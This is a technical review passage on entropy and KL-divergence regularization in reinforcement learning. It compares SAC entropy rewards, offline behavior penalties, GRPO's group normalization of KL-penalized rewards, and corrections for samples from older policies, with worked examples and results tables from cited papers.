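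In a single decision between rewards of 1 and 0, with τ = 1, the better action's probability stays at 0.73 without the added term. With α = 1, its odds grow by a factor of e each round, so its probability goes from 0.73 to 0.88 to 0.95 and approaches 1, as in the hotel example with a moving reference. With α = 0.9, the difference between the learned values settles at 10 instead of 1. The probability is then 0.99995, the same as with an ordinary entropy bonus at a temperature of 0.1.

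Vieillard and colleagues give two reasons why this should help. First, a wider gap between the learned values makes an estimation error less likely to change which action looks best. Second, with α = 1, their bound on the loss depends on the average of the errors across rounds, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Earlier theory gave a similar bound for an explicit KL penalty, but only if the policy update is exact, which with a deep network would require storing every previous policy. Here the update is just a softmax of the current values, which can be computed exactly when the set of actions is finite.

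They tested the method on 60 Atari games by modifying DQN, a standard deep Q-learning algorithm, with α = 0.9 and τ = 0.03. The median score rose from 71 to 124 percent of the human level. Part of this gain came from a better optimizer that they introduced at the same time. With that optimizer, adding only the entropy bonus to DQN did not improve scores further, but adding the log-probability as well raised them substantially.

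## Does counting future entropy or divergence help in control tasks?

Counting future entropy rarely raises the reward an agent earns in control tasks, and it clearly lowered the reward in several experiments. Counting future divergence from a reference policy helped a little in one large comparison on fixed datasets and made almost no difference in another. In both settings, most of the benefit came from the local term in the policy update.

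### A small difference on Atari

Schulman and colleagues compared a well-tuned A2C agent that used a local entropy bonus with a version that also counted entropy in the returns. Both used a temperature of 0.01 and trained for 320 million frames per Atari game, with three random seeds. Counting entropy in the returns gave the same scores or possibly higher ones. The comparison slightly favored the local version because they had tuned the settings only for that one.

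A large effect was unlikely at this temperature. An Atari controller has at most 18 actions, so even a completely random choice earns an entropy reward of 0.01 × log 18 ≈ 0.03, while these agents usually receive a reward of 1 for scoring.

The same paper tested soft Q-learning at a temperature of 0.1. The version with an entropy bonus did slightly better than standard Q-learning, but the version with a KL penalty to a uniform policy did worse. The gain may have come from the constant difference between the bonus and the penalty rather than from the added randomness. This evidence is weak because each game had only two runs.

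### An agent that avoids finishing

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) tested the question on a much larger scale in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* They distinguish an entropy cost, which appears only in the actor's loss, from an entropy reward, which the critic adds to the value of future states. Standard SAC uses both, and their SACLite variant drops the reward. SACZero keeps both but centers the entropy reward on zero by subtracting a running average.

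Their simplest task is a chain of five nodes. The agent starts at the left end and receives a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. At each step it picks a number between −1 and 1. Numbers of 0.8 or more move it right, and all others move it left. A uniform choice over this range has an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69, which adds an entropy reward of 0.14 per step at a temperature of 0.2. Each step then brings a net gain of about 0.09 instead of a loss of 0.05. With a discount of 0.99, wandering forever is worth about 9, whereas reaching the right end stops these gains.

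The agent also gets a negative entropy reward when it moves right on purpose. It has to confine its choice to an interval of width 0.2, where the entropy is at most log 0.2 ≈ −1.6. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative.) The entropy reward for such a step is therefore at most −0.32.

With the temperature fixed at 0.2, SAC rarely reached the end, while SACLite and SACZero learned the task. SAC usually adjusts its temperature automatically, lowering it when the policy is more random than a chosen target and raising it when it is less random. With this adjustment, SAC eventually succeeded every time, but it learned more slowly because the incentive to keep wandering disappears only when the entropy reward drops below 0.05.

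Whether the entropy reward is positive or negative depends on the units of the action. If the controls ran from −0.1 to 0.1, a uniform choice would have an entropy of log 0.2, and at the same temperature the agent would lose 0.32 in reward per step. It would then try to end the episode sooner, even in a task that rewards staying alive. Yu and colleagues call both effects reward inflation. They arise because the entropy reward applies to every step before the episode ends and to none after it. When Yu and colleagues changed the chain so that the last node no longer ended the episode, all three methods spent 47 of the 50 steps at that node, which is optimal.

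A simulated two-legged robot showed the same problem in a more natural task. It could earn 300 for walking the whole course and lost 100 for falling, which also ended the episode. Yu and colleagues started the temperature at 1. The robot has four motors, so fully random actions would earn an entropy bonus of about 4 × log 2 ≈ 2.8 per step, or more than 4,000 over the 1,600-step limit. After about a million training steps, most SAC episodes lasted until the time limit. In one typical failure, the robot did the splits and stayed on the ground without moving forward.

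The automatic temperature adjustment had removed most of the entropy reward by about 1.2 million steps, but SAC was still struggling to recover at 2 million steps. SACLite and SACZero abandoned such behavior quickly. Lowering the temperature during training therefore doesn't necessarily undo what the agent learned while the temperature was high.

### The larger benchmarks

Yu and colleagues then compared the methods on 26 continuous-control tasks, with nine seeds each. They report the results mainly as training curves:

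| Benchmark | Tasks | SAC compared with SACLite | SACZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-arm manipulation | 4 | Much worse at pushing and at pick-and-place | Matched SACLite at pushing, but worse at sliding and pick-and-place |
| Box2D (walking, landing, racing) | 4 | Much worse on the normal walking task | Worse than SACLite on the harder walking task |
| MuJoCo locomotion | 4 | About equal | Better than SAC only on HalfCheetah |
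| DeepMind control suite | 8 | Much worse on three, about equal on five | No better than SAC |
| Safety Gym | 6 | Slower to learn, and less safe when pushing | About equal to SACLite |

Reward inflation can't explain all these results, because episodes in the manipulation, DeepMind and Safety Gym tasks don't end early. Yu and colleagues propose two other causes. The first is that the critic has to learn a moving target. In the manipulation tasks, where the discount is 0.98, a constant entropy reward of 1 per step would add 50 to every value, and the critic has to unlearn this offset as the temperature falls. The second is that the entropy reward changes which states have high values, which pulls the policy away from the task.

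SACZero helps separate these explanations, because centering removes the offset but leaves the differences between states. It recovered the lost performance at pushing and in Safety Gym, which suggests that a moving target was the cause there. It didn't help on the DeepMind tasks, which points to distraction as the cause. Starting with a temperature of 0.1 reduced the harm in some tasks but hurt SACLite on the harder walking task, which apparently needed strong exploration early.

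Supporters of the full objective also argue that it makes policies robust to changes in the environment. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained agents to cross a two-dimensional map, then added an obstacle the agents had never seen. SACLite scored 9.68 on average and SAC 9.46. One small task isn't conclusive, but the entropy cost was enough to produce a robust policy here.

The settings other than entropy in these experiments were known to work reasonably well for SAC, so SACLite's advantage did not come from better tuning. The conclusion covers only continuous actions, but Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, found a similar pattern with discrete ones. SAC's discrete version performs poorly on Atari, and earlier researchers had tried to improve it with extra penalties and changes to the critic. Asad and colleagues removed entropy from the value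 target and kept everything else, including the actor's entropy and the automatic temperature. Performance improved greatly across 20 games with five seeds each, and the simplified method also outperformed the earlier fixes.

This seems to conflict with the A2C comparison, in which future entropy did no harm on six Atari games. A likely reason is the temperature, which was small and fixed in A2C, whereas discrete SAC adjusts it to reach a target entropy and can make it much larger. The critics also differ, since SAC's learns from old experience and A2C's from fresh samples.

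### When entropy outweighs precision

Counting future entropy can also lead an agent away from states where it has to act precisely. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example with two decisions. At the first, half of the actions lead to a good state and half to a bad one. In the good state, actions within a band covering a tenth of the action range receive a reward of 1, and all others receive −20. In the bad state, every action receives −1.

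With a temperature of 1, a policy in the good state has to stay within the narrow band, while one in the bad state can act completely at random. The difference in entropy is log 10 ≈ 2.3, which is more than the difference of 2 in reward. After discounting, the soft value is −0.603 for the good state and −0.304 for the bad one. Applying the formulas for the two objectives to the first decision gives:

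| | Chooses the good state | Chooses the bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Future entropy counted | 43% | 57% |
| Local bonus only | 88% | 12% |

SAC's bell-shaped policy can't represent an even split between the two halves well. In the experiment, its average action settled in the middle of the bad half.

Zhang and colleagues generalize the example to any control problem with continuous actions. They insert states in which some actions continue the original task and others lead to a dead end. By adjusting the width of each set of actions and the reward at the dead end, they can give an inserted state any soft value without changing the best ordinary policy. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy can therefore be as bad as the worst policy in the original problem. This proves that such traps can exist but doesn't show how common they are.

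SAC did worse than PPO in all three simulations used to look for traps: a fast vehicle, a four-rotor drone and a four-legged robot. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of future entropy, because PPO ran without an entropy bonus and differs from SAC in many other ways. On three other tasks SAC did better, and PPO sometimes got stuck because it stopped exploring too soon.

A more direct test used two critics, an ordinary one and a soft one with entropy in its targets. Where the two differed strongly, the actor used the ordinary critic. This improved SAC on the vehicle and drone tasks. In one critical state, the ordinary critic gave higher values to a small range of actions that would bring the vehicle back to its path, while the soft critic gave higher values to a broad range of actions that would take it further away.

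The distortion can also help. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, the soft critic steered the robot toward leaning forward when the ordinary critic still rated a safer pose higher. Leaning forward was a step toward faster hopping. Counting future entropy can therefore help an agent through a stage that looks unpromising, provided the unfamiliar states lead to better behavior and the agent can recover from mistakes.

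### Why theory and practice disagree

The soft-value theory in the previous section favors the full objective because that objective has a unique solution, while the local update can settle on a poor one. But the theory is about maximizing reward plus entropy, and these experiments measure only reward. An algorithm can solve the full problem exactly and still get less reward, as the two-decision example shows.

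The theoretical danger of the local update also depends on the temperature. The bad solution for the working robot disappeared once the temperature fell below about 0.35, and many practical agents train mostly well below that. At a very low temperature, the two objectives favor policies with similar rewards, so the full version offers little advantage. The harm from future entropy occurs earlier, when the temperature is high and the critic is still learning.

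Exploration doesn't require future entropy either. Yu and colleagues found that most of the practical benefit came from the actor's own entropy term.

Asad and colleagues narrow the gap between theory and practice. They give the actor and the critic separate entropy weights and prove convergence guarantees for unequal weights in problems small enough to list every state and action. But the local objective is still ambiguous at a fixed temperature in their framework. When the critic has no entropy term, one of their updates stops only where the policy is a softmax of its ordinary values, the same condition that gave the working robot two stable solutions.

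Entropy in the value target does not always destabilize the critic. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) trained critics on targets that add up rewards and entropy over several recorded steps before using a predicted value for the rest. An earlier study had found the intermediate entropy terms destabilizing and kept only the last one. In about 27,000 runs across 14 tasks and several algorithms, the version with every entropy term worked well, and it improved on ordinary SAC most clearly in continuous control. Every SAC variant in the study kept future entropy, so the results do not show that keeping it is better than leaving it out.

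### Divergence penalties on fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset, without any chance to try new actions. If the critic overrates an action that is missing from the data, the policy moves toward it and no new experience corrects the mistake. A common remedy is to penalize divergence from the behavior policy, the one that produced the data. The penalty can go in two places:

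value target = r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − β_c D(s′))

actor loss = −Q(s, a) + β_a D(s)

D(s) measures how far the policy's choice in state s is from the data. When β_c = 0, the penalty covers only the divergence in the current state. A positive β_c also lowers the critic's value estimate for an action based on the divergence that follows it.

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the local penalty with one that uses the same weight in both places. They collected a million steps of experience from each of five behavior policies on each of four simulated robots. For every method and robot, they tried six learning rates and five penalty weights, and ran five seeds. With KL as the divergence, the average returns over the five datasets were:

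| Robot | Actor only | Actor and value target | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,233 | 2,561 | 15% |
| HalfCheetah | 6,074 | 6,169 | 2% |
| Hopper | 2,040 | 2,389 | 17% |
| Walker2d | 2,860 | 3,096 | 8% |

Penalizing divergence in both the reward and the loss won on 19 of the 20 datasets with KL, and in 67 of 80 comparisons across the four divergences Wu and colleagues tried. This advantage is more consistent than any found for future entropy. One likely reason is that future divergence is informative in this setting, because an action that leads to unfamiliar choices also leads to values that the critic is more likely to estimate wrongly.

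However, the combined penalty was slightly more sensitive to its settings. Wu and colleagues chose the best settings by running the policies in the real simulator, which an engineer with only a fixed dataset can't do. Some of the advantage may therefore be hard to obtain in practice.

The penalty in the value target can also become too large. *FOCAL* (2020) used both versions to train agents that adapt to a family of related tasks from fixed data. On complex tasks such as Ant, the value penalty usually needed an extremely large weight before training converged. The learned values then became very negative and the critic's gradients exploded, while the local penalty kept the values close to the real returns. Accumulation helps explain this, since with a discount of 0.99, a penalty of 10 per step lowers a long-run value by about 1,000.

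Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave the two penalties separate weights. Their algorithm, ReBRAC, measures divergence by the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. They removed one part at a time and reported normalized scores over four new seeds:

| Version | Locomotion | Maze navigation | Hand manipulation | All 36 datasets |
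|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| One shared weight | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
| No penalty in value target | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| No penalty in actor loss | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |

Removing the future penalty lowered scores by less than one point on average, whereas removing the local penalty made the agent fail at most tasks. This difference arises because the value target penalizes an action for divergence at the next state, but not for the action's own distance from the data. Without the actor's local penalty, nothing directly discourages the policy from choosing an unfamiliar action in the current state.

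The best ratio of actor weight to critic weight varied widely. It was 100:1 for one Hopper dataset and 1:50 for one Walker2d dataset. Yet tuning the two weights separately gained only 0.6 points over the best shared weight, so the precise ratio seems to matter little on average.

Tarasov and colleagues found a smaller benefit from the value penalty than Wu and colleagues did, perhaps partly because ReBRAC's critic already avoids the errors that the penalty is meant to correct. ReBRAC normalizes the activity within each layer of the critic, which earlier work had found to prevent extreme values for unfamiliar actions. Without this normalization, the average score fell from 72.2 to 38.0.

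## What happens when GRPO normalizes rewards within a group?

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so a KL penalty inside the reward no longer has a fixed strength. When every response to a prompt gets the same score, the penalty's coefficient β cancels out and the penalty becomes the whole training signal. This probably explains why putting the penalty in the reward made training collapse in one study that used GRPO's normalization, but gave the best results in another that didn't divide by the standard deviation.

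### The objective behind the normalized advantage

GRPO gives a response with reward r the advantage

A = (r − m)/s

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, and let p be the pass rate, the probability that the policy answers the prompt correctly. In a very large group, m = p and s = √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting p doesn't change the average gradient, and E[r ∇log π] = ∇p, so the average update for this prompt is

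E[A ∇log π] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

The last step holds because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows more generally that the choice of advantage determines which increasing function of the pass rate the trainer maximizes. That function is p without normalization and close to arcsin √p for GRPO.

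All these functions are highest at p = 1, so they differ mainly in the relative weight they give each prompt. The arcsine multiplies ∇p by 2 when a prompt's pass rate is 50 percent and by 10 when it is 1 or 99 percent.

The arcsine is only approximate because real groups are finite. In a group of two with one right and one wrong answer, the advantages are always 1 and −1, and the average update works out to exactly ∇p. For larger groups, averaging over the possible numbers of right answers gives these multipliers:

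| Pass rate | Groups of 5 | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

*DeepSeekMath* uses groups of 64, and at that size the arcsine describes GRPO's objective well except at extreme pass rates. With groups of five, the multiplier hardly varies, so GRPO in effect maximizes the pass rate itself.

### Putting the penalty in the reward

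Now subtract βD from each reward, where D is the sum of the response's log-ratios (k1). Suppose four responses are all correct and have drifted by D = 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their rewards have a mean of 1 − 0.025β and a standard deviation of 0.0112β. Since β is in both the numerator and the denominator, the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether β is 1 or 0.001. Four wrong responses with the same drift would get the same advantages. (Most software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when β is extremely small.)

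Without a penalty, this group would have no effect on training. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that GRPO learns only from prompts where some responses succeed and others fail. But when the normalized reward includes a penalty, a group of equally good responses affects the model as strongly as a group with both right and wrong answers. With β = 0.04, subtracting the mean alone would give advantages of at most 0.0006. Dividing by the standard deviation makes them more than 2,000 times larger.

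Groups in which every response is correct or every response is wrong also become more common as the model improves. With five responses per prompt, they make up 59 percent of groups at a pass rate of 90 percent, and 95 percent at a pass rate of 99 percent.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the same cancellation for a method that scales each prompt's rewards up or down. The scaling factor multiplies both the centered rewards and their standard deviation, so it cancels out of the advantage. It remains if the trainer subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, or applies the factor after normalizing.

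In a group with both right and wrong responses, β does have an effect, but its strength depends on the prompt. If half the responses are right and the drifts are small, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the penalty. If only one response in 64 is right, the penalty becomes eight times as strong.

For a very large group, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* derives the average update as

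∇(p − β KL(π‖π_ref)) / s̃

where s̃ is the standard deviation of the penalized rewards. Within a single prompt, the reward and the penalty keep their intended ratio. A policy that could treat every prompt separately would therefore still have the ordinary reverse-KL optimum. A real model shares its parameters across prompts, so the division changes which prompts count most, for the penalty as well as for the reward.

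Dividing by s̃ also causes a problem near the optimum. At the optimum, every response has the same penalized reward, so s̃ approaches zero as the policy gets closer. The advantages still have a standard deviation of 1, so sampling noise keeps moving the policy just as strongly.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* gives a different reason for keeping the penalty out of the reward. It takes the intended objective to be 2 arcsin √p − β KL, in which the factor 1/s multiplies the gradient of the pass rate but not that of the penalty. Normalizing the reward and penalty together multiplies both gradients by 1/s, and no single β can correct this for every prompt. The argument is valid for that objective, but a designer who wants to maximize p − β KL could equally object that a loss-side penalty gives the wrong ratio between the two gradients. The paper's experiments also use groups of five, for which the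 arcsine is almost a straight line, so groups with equal scores are a more likely cause of trouble there than the curvature of the objective.

The paper's other objection is that the penalty becomes one number per response, which doesn't show where the drift occurred. Before normalization, that number is still correct on average, like the whole-response sum for "The hotel dazzles", but it is noisier than a return-to-go, especially in responses of thousands of tokens.

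### Where GRPO settles with the penalty in the loss

A penalty in the loss avoids the division, but the reward does not, so normalization still changes how much the penalty counts. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derive GRPO's stationary policies, meaning those that an exact update would leave unchanged. They ignore clipping and analyze the published version with k3 in the loss, which penalizes forward KL (they call it reverse KL). The stationary policy satisfies

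π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

where A(y) is the average normalized advantage of response y when the rest of the group comes from π. This is the forward-KL optimum with the normalized advantage in place of the reward.

In a very large group, A(y) is (r(y) − r̄)/σ, where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the policy. The penalty coefficient is then effectively βσ. As the policy concentrates on one answer, σ shrinks and the penalty loses weight relative to the reward.

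With right-or-wrong rewards, the equation has an explicit solution. If the reference policy's pass rate is p_ref, then

p = (1 + 2β² p_ref + √(1 + 4β² p_ref(1 − p_ref))) / (2(1 + β²))

In the earlier math question, which the reference answers correctly one time in ten, the stationary policy with normalization and β = 0.04 is wrong 0.13 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent for forward KL without normalization. For small β, normalization makes the share of wrong answers roughly proportional to β² instead of β.

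For groups of two, Vojnovic and Yun find

p = (1 − β + √((1 − β)² + 4β p_ref)) / 2

which gives 3.6 percent wrong answers, the same as without normalization. Solving their general equation numerically for other sizes gives 1.8 percent for groups of five and 0.5 percent for groups of 64. An engineer who samples more responses per prompt to reduce noise therefore also weakens the penalty.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) confirmed on a trained model that dividing by the standard deviation can change where GRPO settles. Its reward included a bonus for diverse answers rather than a KL penalty. With groups of four, the division moved the predicted fixed point from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at 0.695. The size of the shift varied irregularly with group size, and the paper uses advantages without the division for all its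 methods.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies the objective as GRPO's formula states it, with exact reverse KL. In each round, the previous policy supplies the mean and standard deviation, and the new policy solves the penalized problem exactly. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the odds of a right answer become

p_new/(1 − p_new) = p_ref/(1 − p_ref) · exp(1/(β √(p_old(1 − p_old))))

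A stationary policy is a fixed point of this rule, where p_new = p_old. Mroueh proves that a stationary policy has a higher pass rate than the reference if the reference is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. But there can be several fixed points, and a pass rate very close to 1 is almost always one of them.

Normalization creates a feedback loop. Once the pass rate exceeds 50 percent, raising it further shrinks the standard deviation, which gives the reward more weight and raises the pass rate again. For the example question with β = 1, the pass rate goes from 10 percent to 76, then 53, and settles at 45. If it starts above about 97 percent, it moves toward 100 percent instead. With β = 0.5, the only fixed point is near 100 percent. Without normalization, the pass rate is 23 percent with β = 1 and 45 percent with β = 0.5. With normalization, a modest reduction in β can therefore remove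 nearly all of the penalty's restraint on the policy.

Mroueh compared the theory with a run on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with β = 0.1 and groups of 16. Over one pass through the data, the average success rate rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. The rate climbed quickly to 1 on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely moved where it started at zero. These patterns all fit the recursion, but the run ended far from the predicted fixed points, because at β = 0.1 the formula predicts almost perfect accuracy on any question the reference model has a realistic chance of answering.

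### Normalizing first and penalizing afterward

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes a method called FRPO that keeps the penalty out of the normalization but still computes it as a plain number:

```
A   = (reward - mean(reward)) / std(reward)   # task reward only
d   = stop_gradient(logp - logp_ref)          # one log-ratio per token
A_t = A - beta * reverse_cumsum(d)            # log-ratios from token t on
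```

The first line ranks the responses by their task reward alone. The last line subtracts the KL return-to-go, so an early token is also penalized for the drift that follows it. The trainer needs no value network or extra passes through the model, because it has already computed the log-ratios.

In the example with four correct responses, the first line gives advantages of zero. With β = 0.01, the first tokens of the responses then get advantages between −0.0001 and −0.0004, so the penalty is as weak as the engineer intended. In very large groups, FRPO follows the exact gradient of 2 arcsin √p − β KL(π‖π_ref), so its stationary policies are the ones Mroueh describes, and there can be more than one.

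FRPO doesn't subtract a baseline from the penalty. This matters less with k1, because the log-ratios can be positive or negative, than with k3, which is never negative and so lowers every token's advantage. The paper tested a baseline for k3 equal to the average penalty per token times the number of tokens remaining. Subtracting this baseline lowered nine of twelve benchmark scores, perhaps because the estimate was too crude. The paper uses k1 by default.

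### How FRPO performed

The paper reports experiments on three Qwen3 base models, trained on about 12,000 math problems with five responses of up to 8,192 tokens per prompt. It compares FRPO with three versions of GRPO: one without a penalty, one with the usual penalty in the loss, and one with the penalty in the reward before normalization. The main measure is pass@16, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

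With the penalty in the reward, training collapsed at all three model sizes. The other methods scored as follows on the two larger models:

| | 4B, no penalty | 4B, loss-side | 4B, FRPO | 30B, no penalty | 30B, loss-side | 30B, FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 41.1 | 53.1 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
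| AMC 2023 | 85.7 | 90.1 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 89.1 | 94.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 64.3 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 77.7 |
| MinervaMath | 55.1 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 58.7 |

At 30 billion parameters, FRPO led on every benchmark, by 1 to 18 points over the next best method. At 4 billion, the loss-side penalty beat FRPO by 5.4 points on AIME 2024 and 8.7 on AIME 2025, and the two were nearly tied on OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. At 1.7 billion, FRPO led on three of the six benchmarks. The results were similar for average accuracy per attempt, with the loss-side penalty ahead on all six benchmarks at 4 billion parameters and FRPO ahead on five of six at 30 billion.

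The results are promising for the largest model but don't establish a general advantage. Compared with no penalty, the loss-side penalty helped on every benchmark at 4 billion parameters and hurt on every one at 30 billion. This reversal could reflect model size or just differences between training runs. The paper's error estimates come from resampling the models' answers, so they don't cover variation between runs. Each year's AIME benchmark has only 30 problems, so 8.7 points is fewer than three problems. The paper also lists β = 0.01 for FRPO but no coefficient for the other two penalties, which makes it hard to judge whether the comparison was fair.

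### Why another study found the reward-side penalty best

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, k1 in the reward trained stably and outperformed k3 in the loss. This doesn't necessarily contradict the collapse, because that study didn't use GRPO's full normalization. Its on-policy runs used the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as each response's baseline, and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Its asynchronous runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but also omits the division.

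With the leave-one-out baseline, the four correct responses would get advantages of about 0.02β, 0.007β, −0.007β and −0.02β. A small β therefore means a small penalty, whether or not the responses differ in score. Vojnovic and Yun similarly find that GRPO has essentially the same objective as ordinary RLHF if the trainer drops the division and uses the gradient of exact reverse KL.

Together, the two studies also make it less likely that training collapsed because the penalty hid which tokens had drifted. *A Comedy of Estimators* summed the penalty over the whole response and gave every token the same advantage, just as the collapsed runs did, so this is not enough to make training collapse. Group size doesn't explain the difference either, since the on-policy runs also used five responses per prompt.

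The on-policy runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* also differed in using Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models instead of Qwen3, and in limiting responses to 1,024 tokens. A penalty summed over 8,192 tokens can be much larger and noisier, which might cause instability even without the division.

*A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings that move the penalty into the reward in three popular training libraries. An engineer who follows the advice to move it, but changes only those settings and keeps GRPO's standard advantages, would get the combination that collapsed.

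Dividing by the standard deviation is the most likely cause of the conflict, but this still needs a direct test. A test could compare two runs that have the same model, data, response length and β, put k1 in the reward, and differ only in whether they divide. If the explanation is right, only the run that divides should collapse, and removing the groups with equal task rewards should prevent much of the damage.

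## What changes when the samples come from an older policy?

With samples from an older policy, k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss no longer give the same update. PPO applies its importance ratio and clipping to a penalty in the reward, as it does to the rest of the advantage, but trainers usually compute that penalty only once, at sampling time. Trainers recompute a penalty in the loss at every update, but the usual version has no importance ratio, so it treats the older policy's samples as if they came from the current one. Trainers can correct both errors token by token, but a full correction for whole responses is usually too noisy to use.

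### Why the samples lag behind

Generating responses is slow, so trainers get several updates out of each batch. They sample a batch from the current policy, split it into smaller batches and update the policy on each one. In the larger runs in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one batch supplies eight updates, so the policy has already changed seven times before the last one. Asynchronous training increases the lag between the policy that generates the responses and the policy being updated. Some machines keep generating responses while others update the policy, and the generating machines receive new parameters only from time to time.

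The software that generates responses also differs from the software that trains the model, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. This mismatch remains even if the policy stops changing.

### What happens without the importance ratio

Let π_old be the policy that produced the samples and w = π/π_old the importance ratio. An average over the current policy's responses is a weighted average over the old ones:

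E_π[f] = E_old[w f]

The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the importance ratio w. If the advantage includes a KL penalty, w multiplies the penalty too, and PPO's clipping applies to the total. Liu and colleagues point out that a loss-side penalty needs its own importance ratio and clipping, and that implementations usually omit both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes GRPO's k3 term as an unbiased estimator of the KL, which is true only if the samples come from the current policy.

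If the penalty isn't multiplied by the importance ratio w = π/π_old, a sample contributes (wA − βc) ∇log π to the update, where A is the advantage and c is the penalty's multiplier, such as 1 − π_ref/π for k3. This equals w(A − (β/w)c) ∇log π, so the effective penalty coefficient is β/w. If a response has become twice as likely since sampling, its penalty has half the intended weight relative to its reward.

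The error can be much larger for k3. In the earlier example, the hotel policy gushes once in a thousand responses and the reference once in ten. The k3 multiplier for a gushing sample is −99, but on-policy batches rarely contain one. If the batch instead comes from an older policy that gushed one time in ten, the average gradient is −9.9 instead of −0.099. The policy would rarely change this much within one batch, but the example shows how old samples can make k3's rare spikes common.

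Even without the ratio, k2 and k3 pull the policy toward the reference, because both are smallest on every sample when π = π_ref, whichever policy produced the samples. Squared-error objectives for off-policy data rely on this property of k2.

k1 in the loss has no such minimum. With on-policy samples its average gradient is zero, but with old samples it becomes

E_old[∇log π] = −∇KL(π_old‖π)

Minimizing this loss pushes the policy away from the one that produced the samples. This may explain a result in *A Comedy of Estimators*. With k1 in the loss, a Qwen2.5 model trained stably at small values of β when each batch was used for one update, but training collapsed at every β tested when each batch was used for four.

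### A penalty frozen at sampling time

Computing the penalty once causes a different error. As Zang notes in a short post comparing PPO with GRPO, the KL term in PPO's reward compares π_old, not the current policy, with the reference. With the importance ratio, the expected penalty during later updates is

E_π[log(π_old/π_ref)] = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_old)

The second KL on the right measures the drift since sampling, which the frozen penalty leaves out. At the first update, the gradient of this KL is zero, so the frozen penalty's gradient is exact. After that, the frozen penalty penalizes further movement in the same direction too weakly. It is also a fixed score for each response, so it doesn't stop repeated updates on one batch from moving all the probability to the response with the highest penalized reward. Clipping and fresh batches have to prevent this.

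In the hotel example, suppose the old policy gushed half the time, the current one gushes 70 percent of the time, and the reference 10 percent. Ignoring clipping, the average gradients are:

| Penalty | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.639 |
| k1 in reward, recomputed at each update | 0.639 |
| k1 in reward, frozen at sampling time | 0.461 |
| k2 in loss, no ratio | 0.676 |
| Exact forward KL | 0.600 |
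| k3 in loss, no ratio | 0.829 |
| k1 in loss, no ratio | −0.200 |

The frozen penalty is 28 percent too weak. k2 in the loss is closer to the exact gradient here, although it lacks the ratio. k3 is 38 percent stronger than the forward KL penalty it would apply on-policy, because plain summaries make up half of the old samples but only 30 percent of the current policy's.

Zang concludes that moving PPO's penalty into the loss requires computing the KL over the whole vocabulary. The full computation would remove the error from sampling each token, but an importance ratio would also remove it with much less computation.

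If the policy stops changing, π equals π_old and both errors disappear, apart from the mismatch between the two kinds of software. Lag alone therefore affects the strength of the penalty and the stability of training more than it affects the policy that training would settle on with k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss.

### Putting the ratio into the loss

Zhang and colleagues correct GRPO's penalty by multiplying k3 by w and differentiating both factors. As in the on-policy case, the two parts of the derivative add up to the log-ratio, now weighted by w:

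∇(w k3) = w log(π/π_ref) ∇log π

Weighting the penalty by the importance ratio w gives the reverse-KL gradient for samples from an older policy, 0.639 in the example, provided that w stays differentiable. With a stop-gradient on w, only w(1 − π_ref/π) ∇log π remains, and the penalty's gradient becomes that of forward KL, which is 0.600.

Their framework, regularized policy gradient (RPG), derives the weights for both directions of KL when the reference is π_old itself. The same steps work for a fixed reference:

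| Penalty | Multiplier on ∇log π | If the reference is π_old |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | w log(π/π_ref) | w log w |
| Forward KL | w − π_ref/π_old | w − 1 |

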